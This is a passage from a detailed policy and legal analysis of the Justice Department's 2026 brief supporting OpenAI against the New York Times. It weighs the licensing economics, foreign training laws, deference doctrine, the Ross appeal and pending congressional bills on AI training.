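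Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, proposes a further-reaching option, a statutory license that would let developers train on all copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. A rate-setting board would review the fee periodically. Developers would no longer have to find each owner, but somebody would still have to decide who gets the money. The Copyright Office had advised against compulsory licenses of this kind.

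### The largest technology companies

The Department's claim that license fees would produce an oligopoly has some academic support. Lemley and Noti-Victor, two law professors, ask why companies such as OpenAI and Amazon pay for content that they may be entitled to use for free. One possible answer is that each deal helps establish a licensing market, which makes it harder for the next company to claim fair use. OpenAI trained its early models without paying, but a startup starting now might have to pay from the outset or defend itself in court against a plaintiff who can cite dozens of licenses.

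The professors call this "anticompetitive acquiescence." They acknowledge that developers may have other reasons to sign, such as avoiding uncertainty, and that intent to hurt rivals is hard to prove. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending copyright suits.

Peukert reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that companies act strategically. Companies need specialized staff to negotiate licenses and check compliance, and a startup may need nearly as many as a large company. A large developer can also buy exclusive rights to an archive and shut out its rivals.

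Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, doubts that small developers would have to pay. A copyright suit over training costs about as much to bring against a four-person startup as against a large company, but the startup would go bankrupt before paying a large judgment. Jing points out that publishers and other copyright owners have mostly sued well-funded companies. She compares them with firms that buy patents to sue over them. In research on those firms, a company's odds of being sued by one roughly doubled with each standard deviation of additional cash.

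This is limited comfort to a startup, which would have to build its business on copying that a court had declared unlawful. Investors might refuse to fund it, and if it succeeded, it would have enough money to be worth suing. Jing takes the concern about investors seriously but thinks the effect would be small if they know that owners rarely sue poor companies. She also concedes that collective licensing bodies could make it much cheaper to pursue small developers.

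Shah makes the simpler objection that the cost of computing already keeps most companies from building leading models. Few can spend the billions of dollars required, so most AI startups build products on other companies' models. This considerably weakens the Department's claim, because license fees could not create a concentration that already exists. They could still make it worse, especially for companies that train smaller models on modest budgets.

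Whether paid licensing would raise barriers for new AI companies depends on how the law or the parties set the fee. A flat charge of $4 billion a year would exclude almost every company. A charge of 2.7 percent of computing costs would take $2.7 million from a company that spends $100 million, a burden it could survive. Peukert wants the largest developers to pay most of the total, and García, another contributor to the same *ProMarket* series, argues that compulsory licenses would lower the barriers for new AI companies. The Department treats higher barriers as a likely consequence of any paid licensing, but the evidence supports that mainly for private deals and flat fees.

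Stratton quotes comments to the Copyright Office in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that licensing training data would shut out small startups, while a company worth billions "might be able to afford" it. Anthropic also told the Office that only the best-funded organizations could manage it. These comments support the Department's concern about startups, but they make it harder to argue that companies like OpenAI cannot pay.

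### Established media and small publishers

The Department expects license fees to "disproportionately benefit legacy media outlets" because they have published so much. It is probably right about who would collect the most money. Peukert also thinks only the largest owners can negotiate directly with AI companies, and *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites *Nieman Lab*'s observation that small publishers have seen little licensing revenue from OpenAI.

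R Street Institute's *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026) makes the fullest argument on the Department's side. It cites figures showing that 212 American counties have no local news source and another 1,525 have only one. The Times competes with local papers for the one news subscription most people will ever buy, so a payment to the Times would strengthen a rival of the papers struggling most.

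But a ruling for OpenAI would not correct that imbalance. The Department expects publishers to keep selling access to current and paywalled material, and the largest publishers have the advantage in that market too. Small publishers have struggled to get deals while the law is uncertain, and they would have less to bargain with if the law clearly let developers train for free. According to Abu-Fadel, *Nieman Lab* noted that a precedent in publishers' favor could give small publishers more leverage. The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, both nonprofits, are suing on their own behalf.

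The Department also calls the fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". They would resemble subsidies only if developers were entitled to use the articles for free, which is what the Department is trying to prove in this case. If training requires permission, a fee is an ordinary payment for something the developer uses, and a publisher that supplied more articles would receive more.

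#### AI tools for small newsrooms

The Department also argues that LLMs help small publishers catch up with large ones. Its example is a writer with little money who generates an image for an article instead of paying for a photograph. It adds that LLMs can direct readers to sources that disagree with the mainstream press.

The R Street Institute has better examples of how AI can help local news. A $10 million program run by the Lenfest Institute for Journalism places AI specialists in local newsrooms to build tools for reporting and raising revenue. Other grants have paid for software that searches public records and for chatbots that answer readers' questions from a newspaper's own archive. For a newspaper with two employees, a cheaper way to cover school board meetings could matter more than a small payment from OpenAI for training data.

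However, LLMs help small newsrooms catch up only if they help them more than their larger rivals, and the Times can use LLMs too. The Department says that it does, but its example is poor. Abu-Fadel reports that the phrase "conceptualize and edit" referred to a freelance contributor to the *Modern Love* column who had not made the disclosure the newspaper requires. In the Department's example of the generated image, the photographer, another small creator, also loses work to the tool.

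The larger gap is between the claim that the tools are useful and the conclusion that training should be free. R Street Institute says a licensing requirement would make the tools more expensive and less capable, but it does not estimate by how much. If fees added only a few percent to a developer's costs, a local newspaper might barely notice the difference in its software bill. The newspaper could lose much more if a court ordered OpenAI to destroy its models, as the Times originally requested. R Street Institute also mentions that risk, but a court could require payment without ordering destruction.

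### Training rules in Europe, Japan and China

Associate Attorney General Woodward also promised in his social media post about the brief that the administration would not leave the country "at a disadvantage relative to our foreign adversaries" (quoted in Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*). The Department's brief does not describe any other country's copyright law. These are the main rules in the three places that people most often compare with the United States.

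| Place | Rule on training | Does the developer have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A company may copy works it can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has opted out | Only for works whose owners have opted out |
| Japan | A company may copy works for data analysis, including for profit, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests | Usually not |
| China | The Copyright Law, as revised in 2020, has no exception written for AI training, and 2023 rules tell providers of public AI services to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property | On paper, probably, but much depends on enforcement |

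The European rules do not support the Department's claim. They give copyright owners more control over training than the administration wants American owners to have, and OpenAI complained in 2025 about the uncertainty that opt-outs cause. Constantin notes in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026) that the EU's AI Act also applies its copyright obligations to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. American developers who sell in Europe therefore have to deal with those rules even if Judge Stein decides that training is fair use. It is less certain how far Europe can enforce them over copying done elsewhere, because the AI Act's statement that the rules apply regardless of location is in its introductory recitals, which help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

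Japan is the Department's clearest example of a country where developers can train without paying. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act, in force since 2019, covers commercial data analysis, and owners cannot opt out simply by objecting. It may not cover copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis. But Japan is an ally, and its AI companies are not the leaders even though its law is one of the most permissive in the world, so free training data is evidently not enough by itself to put a country ahead.

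If training in the United States became expensive, a company might move it to a country with a law like Japan's, because American copyright law generally does not apply to copying done entirely abroad. The United States could then lose some investment without American authors being paid. The Department did not make this argument, although it may be stronger than the one it made about adversaries.

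China's formal rules are no more generous than American ones, but enforcement differs. The Department's reference to countries that do not "consistently respect" American intellectual property describes this better than a claim about Chinese law would. An American newspaper would struggle to find out what a Chinese developer had trained on, and would struggle even more to collect a fee. Shah accepts that developers in adversary countries would probably not have to pay for licenses, but asks whether the United States should give up its respect for intellectual property because its adversaries have.

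Some publishers have found the comparison with China insulting. In March 2025, newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, including the *Boston Herald* and the *Chicago Tribune*, ran an editorial about OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the White House. They complained that the two companies were claiming, "we kid you not", that defeating the Chinese Communist Party required stealing the work of American journalists, as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Wants ‘License to Steal’ Copyrighted Material in Plea to Trump*.

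The editorial doesn't answer the economic point that a cost borne by only one competitor is a disadvantage. But if the cost is around 3 percent of spending on computing, differences in chips, electricity and engineering talent could easily matter more. The disadvantage would be more serious if owners could refuse permission and American models had to be trained without important material. Meta told the Copyright Office that no single work should be that important, because training data is "highly substitutable" as long as the whole collection is large and diverse. A developer could probably manage if one publisher refused to sell, but not if it lost access to most of the web.

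### National security

The Department of Justice begins with a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that failing to adopt and integrate AI could hinder national security. The GAO's examples of uses for AI include analyzing intelligence, improving drones and recommending where to aim missiles. The Department reasons from this warning that legal rules threaten the country's security if they make it "significantly more difficult" to develop a robust AI industry.

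The GAO's warning is good evidence that AI matters to the military, but it concerns whether the government uses the technology, not whether OpenAI pays for newspaper articles. To connect the two, the Department would have to show that licensing would make AI significantly harder to develop, and in footnote 13 it declined to say whether licensing was impractical.

The security argument is much stronger against an order to destroy models or stop offering them. Government agencies might suddenly lose tools they use, and a developer might need a long time to train replacements. Judge Stein could avoid that without deciding that training is fair use, by limiting the remedy to money or by giving the companies time to obtain licenses.

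The government could also protect military projects by using 28 U.S.C. § 1498, which Congress wrote to cover government use of copyrighted material. If the government authorized a contractor's copying under that statute, the copyright owners could seek compensation from the United States but could not stop the contractor's work.

The Department adds that LLMs can benefit the public by helping security officials draw conclusions from facts such as those the Times reports, but someone has to pay reporters to find those facts. The Associated Press quotes the Times's spokesperson as saying that free copying would undermine the human-created content "which AI needs to function". Peukert similarly expects creators to publish less or put their work behind paywalls if developers don't pay them, which would leave later models with older and narrower material.

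Peukert supports his point about old data with an experiment in which personalized news recommendations became completely ineffective after a day and a half without new data on users' clicks. The experiment tested the loss of click data, not articles, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an LLM would get worse if newspapers closed. The Department counts the cost of licensing to American AI but does not consider this possible harm from not licensing, and nobody has yet measured either well.

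## How much weight the brief carries in court, in government and in Congress

Judge Stein decides what the Copyright Act means and does not have to accept anything in the brief, including the Department's predictions about national security. Because the government is not a party, it could not appeal a ruling against OpenAI, but it could file another brief if OpenAI appealed.

### When the government's view persuades a judge

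In *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004), the Supreme Court wrote that the US government's views on the meaning of a statute "merit no special deference", but that it might defer to the State Department's opinion on how a particular lawsuit would affect foreign policy. Maria Altmann was suing Austria to recover Klimt paintings that the Nazis had taken from her family. The government supported Austria's reading of the statute on suits against foreign states, but the Court ruled for Altmann.

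Most of the Justice Department's brief in the OpenAI case concerns the meaning of section 107, so under *Altmann* the weight of that part depends on how persuasive its reasoning is. The national security argument is closer to the judgments courts leave to the executive branch. But the Department made only a general prediction about rules that burden AI developers, and it submitted no statement from any defense or intelligence official about what would happen if OpenAI lost.

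The government's record in fair use cases is mixed. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that Google's copying of Oracle's code was not fair use, and the Court held that it was. The Department now calls that decision "instructive" without mentioning that it had supported Oracle. In *Warhol*, the government urged the justices to consider only the licensing of the portrait to a magazine, and the majority did so.

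The *Warhol* brief offered the justices a narrow way to decide a difficult case. If the OpenAI brief persuades Judge Stein, it may be because it would similarly let him rule on training without first resolving every dispute about ChatGPT's answers.

### Loper Bright and the Part 3 report

In a footnote on market dilution, the Department of Justice told Judge Stein that Perlmutter's understanding "does not warrant deference." It cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had for forty years generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered.

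Sterne Kessler finds it notable that the government "attacks its own copyright office". This is notable partly because the government argues that the Office belongs to the executive branch in the lawsuit over Perlmutter's removal.

The Department is right that Judge Stein owes the Part 3 report no deference, but he would not have owed it *Chevron* deference before 2024 either. *Chevron* mainly covered rules that Congress had authorized an agency to make with the force of law. The Part 3 report is advice to Congress, and the Office described dilution as uncharted territory.

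*Loper Bright* also lets judges consider an agency's views. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which the Court left in place, the weight of those views depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, and how consistent it has been. Judge Stein may therefore find the report persuasive, though he is not bound by it.

The same reasoning limits deference to the Justice Department, probably more strictly. Congress has not put the Department in charge of interpreting section 107, and the Supreme Court said in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that judges should not defer to an agency's "convenient litigating position". The Department did not ask for the deference it said the Office should not get.

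On fair use as a whole, the Office has a stronger claim than the Department to respect under *Skidmore*. The Office considered more than 10,000 comments, and the Copyright Act directs the Register to assist federal departments and the judiciary on copyright questions. The Department took no public comments, and its position is hard to reconcile with the narrower view of transformative use it took in 2020.

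The Office and the Department are more closely matched on dilution. The Office devoted only a few pages to the theory, while the Department addressed *Authors Guild v. Google* more fully. Judge Stein will have to decide what that precedent means, whichever agency he finds more convincing.

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that publishing a final version of the report could formalize the Copyright Office's view and give plaintiffs some support. The final version might look more authoritative than the pre-publication one, but it would still be only advice.

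### Ross Intelligence's notice to the Third Circuit

The brief soon came up in another case. *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States' Statement of Interest* (2026), a September 4 post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reported that Ross had told the appeals court about the Department's position in a Rule 28(j) letter. Parties use these short letters to alert appellate judges to new authorities after filing their briefs. The blogger, who had joined an amicus brief supporting Ross, predicted that other AI companies would also tell courts about the Department's position.

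Ross was appealing the ruling that it had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's headnotes to train its legal search engine. The judges had already heard argument on June 11. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reports that they seemed ready to address AI training directly, and that the case had attracted more than 20 amicus briefs.

Ross had also raised national security in March, when it pointed the judges to Anthropic's filings in a dispute with the Defense Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross said the filings confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models. The Justice Department's brief gave Ross a similar argument from the government itself.

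Thomson Reuters told the court on September 10 that the government's statement did not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. It had good grounds for saying so, because the Department had written only about LLMs, and much of its argument rests on how many different things an LLM can do. Ross's program had one function, finding relevant passages in about ten million court opinions.

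The way Ross trained the program also hurt its case. Each memo from its contractor paired a legal question, often based on a headnote, with four to six passages from opinions, each rated on a scale from "great" to "irrelevant." The "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw's editors had already linked to the headnote. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

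The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on September 29. Ross's letter did not change the result, whatever the judges thought of it. Judge Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that the case appeared to concern the future of AI legal technology, but said "appearances can be deceiving." She noted that courts regularly apply established copyright principles to new technology.

The decision covers only whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair, the two questions the trial judge had sent to the appeals court early. The rest of the case remains with the trial court in Delaware, unless Ross obtains further review.

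Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling on fair use and on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger argument is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the judge's language. It would not help OpenAI much with a 2,000-word investigation or a novel, which another writer could have written in many different ways.

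### Surprise at the copyright agencies

The Justice Department apparently did not coordinate its position with the government's copyright specialists. Unnamed sources told Axios that the filing had surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office (Fischer and Flynn, 2026, *DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise*). Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond.

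Section 517 does not require the Department to consult anyone, so the filing is valid even if the report is correct. But Fischer (2026) notes in a follow-up article, *Democrats probe DOJ's role in OpenAI copyright fight*, that a statement of interest is supposed to give the official position of the whole government. If the two agencies that advise on copyright did not know about this filing, Judge Stein has less reason to think it reflects the government's combined expertise.

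The surprise at the Patent and Trademark Office may be more significant, because that office belongs to Trump's own administration. The Department could have predicted the objections from the head of the Copyright Office, since Trump had been trying to remove her for more than a year and her report took a different view of training.

The absence of career antitrust attorneys among the signatories is less surprising, since they are not the obvious people to write about fair use.

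The Department has taken sides in several other disputes involving media or AI companies:

- In 2025 it supported an antitrust claim against several news outlets by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr.
- In June 2026 it asked a judge in Mississippi to dismiss a suit that the NAACP and environmental groups had brought against Elon Musk's xAI over data center construction. Waldvogel reports that it cited national security there too.
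- In September 2026 it backed Paramount Skydance's request that state attorneys general post a bond while they try to block its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

Fischer and Flynn see a pattern of helping AI firms, friendly media companies and parties that target certain outlets. They add that the Department used a small group of lawyers to settle its case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that career attorneys on the case learned of the settlement when the court did.

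These cases raise different legal questions, and the Department could be right in any of them. The pattern, like the bad briefs Masnick complains of, matters more for judging the Department's predictions than for judging its reading of the case law.

Associate Attorney General Woodward defended the brief in a social media post, which Waldvogel quotes, that combined a claim about copyright law with a warning about foreign adversaries. The two arguments don't depend on each other. If the publishers are plainly wrong about the law, OpenAI should win even if the ruling has no effect on China. If they are right, the threat from China is a reason for Congress to change the law, but a judge could not use it to override the statute. Woodward's defense also doesn't explain why the Department filed without the copyright agencies.

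### Questions from members of Congress

In November, a group of House Democrats asked for that explanation in a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine circulated the letter, and Fischer reported on November 17 that six colleagues had also signed it, including Ro Khanna and Raja Krishnamoorthi. They wrote that they were "alarmed" that the Department had not consulted the two agencies, and asked why it had intervened after the White House said the courts should resolve the question.

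The members asked the Department for all drafts of the statement and other documents used to prepare it. They also asked it to name any outside company or organization that had supplied legal analysis, briefing materials or other communications about the statement. They requested answers by the end of November. The Department did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment.

OpenAI asked the government in March 2025 to consider stating its views in litigation, but that does not show that the company was involved in writing the brief. The Department of Justice did cite a page from OpenAI's website and a slide its lawyers had shown in court, but anyone could have found both. The documents the members requested would be much better evidence.

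The members of Congress who signed the letter may not get what they asked for soon. Individual members cannot force the Department to answer, and no Republican had signed when Fischer wrote about the letter. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and committee chairs could then issue subpoenas. The Department would probably resist handing over drafts, since the executive branch usually treats them as confidential.

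Three other lawmakers, Jamie Raskin, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, filed one of the amicus briefs that Judge Stein accepted on November 6. All three are senior Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright legislation. Hendrix also lists a brief for the defendants joined by former Republican senator Rick Santorum and former Democratic representative Rick Boucher.

These briefs do not bind the judge either, because Congress makes law by passing statutes. Courts also give little weight to what later members think an earlier Congress meant, and none of these five was in Congress when it wrote fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976.

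### Bills on AI training

Congress could settle the question by amending section 107, but in March the White House asked it not to interfere with the courts. Several Republicans have sponsored or drafted legislation that would make developers liable for training or require them to disclose their training data.

| Measure | Main supporters | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Let individuals sue over the use of their data and copyrighted works in training | Introduced in the Senate, July 2025 |
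| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Marsha Blackburn (R) | Declare that training on copyrighted works is not fair use | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| COPIED Act (S. 1396) | Maria Cantwell (D), Marsha Blackburn (R) | Create liability for some training on copyrighted material | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| TRAIN Act | Peter Welch (D), Blackburn and Hawley (R) in the Senate; Madeleine Dean (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) in the House | Let copyright owners obtain training records | Introduced in both chambers |
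| CLEAR Act (S. 3813) | Adam Schiff (D), John Curtis (R) | Require notice to the Register of Copyrights of works used in training | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, February 2026 |

#### Hawley and Blackburn

On July 16, 2025, a week before Trump said that paying for every article was "not doable", Hawley chaired a hearing on what its title called the AI industry's "Mass Ingestion of Copyrighted Works" (McDermott, 2025, *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies' Mass Theft*). One witness, the attorney Maxwell Pritt, accused developers of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in American history. The novelist David Baldacci said he felt that someone had stolen everything he had ever created. Edward Lee, whose article on dilution the Justice Department later cited, also testified.

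Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill later that month. AdExchanger's *Sorry, LLMs, Congress Might Make It a Whole Lot Harder to Train* explains that it would create a federal right to sue over misused data, including copyrighted material, but would protect individuals rather than larger entities. George R.R. Martin could presumably sue over his novels. The Times generally owns what its staff reporters write, but it might not be able to sue over the hospital investigation. A freelancer who had kept the copyright in an article could sue.

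Hawley disagrees with the White House on more than copyright. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a September 30 hearing at which he called for new AI regulations, which also put him at odds with much of his party. He was promoting a planned bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents.

Blackburn's draft contradicts the administration more directly. She released it on March 18, two days before the White House published the Framework. The law firm Alston & Bird says the draft generally reflects the White House's AI priorities but would make training on copyrighted works "per se not fair use". A judge would then no longer weigh the four factors. The Copyright Office did not go nearly that far, since it expected some research uses to be fair.

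The law professor Mark Lemley objects that the draft could protect companies that have already trained their models. "It might grandfather in the existing models, locking in an oligopoly," he says in S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026). He adds that even those models would be hard to improve, because developers would have to rely on a small, unrepresentative set of public-domain works. Developers could also buy licenses, but Lemley's concern is serious if Sag is right that licensing cannot cover billions of works. The concern applies more strongly to a flat ban on fair use than to a rule that requires payment only where a licensing market exists.

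Neither proposal would necessarily decide the New York case. Courts usually apply a new statute only to later conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and OpenAI copied the disputed works years ago.

#### Disclosure, piracy and the Copyright Office

The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would not change fair use. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner use an administrative subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on particular works, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In August, the tracker still listed the bill as introduced. The CLEAR Act would instead require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights. The Writers Guild of America West and ASCAP support it, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

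Both bills would help authors who suspect a company has copied their books but cannot prove it. They also fit more easily with the Framework, because an author who learned that a developer had used a novel would still have to persuade a judge that the use was unfair. That may make it easier for Republicans such as Curtis and Moran to support them.

Senators proposed another disclosure measure in September 2026. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it against certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

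In early October, Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* reported that members of Congress had introduced related bills in both chambers to let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Such orders might make it harder for a developer in the United States to download a library of pirated books, but they would not determine whether the developer could train on books it had already downloaded.

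A bill about the Copyright Office has advanced further than the training bills. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. Mullin (2026) says in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that supporters presented the bill as a technical reorganization, but that it would fundamentally change the Office. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports OpenAI in the New York case. The bill would not amend section 107, but it could affect who advises Congress on that section.

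#### The next Congress

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, thinks the new Congress might be the first to attempt a comprehensive law on AI and copyright. She writes that its options include compulsory licenses, collective licensing, a right for creators to opt out, and leaving the matter to the courts.

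Democratic control may help the sponsors get hearings and votes, but Trump can veto what Congress passes. A law requiring developers to get permission would contradict the view of training that he and the White House have repeatedly stated. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override, which would take many more Republicans than Hawley and Blackburn. A disclosure law is probably easier to pass, since Trump could sign it without giving up his position on fair use.
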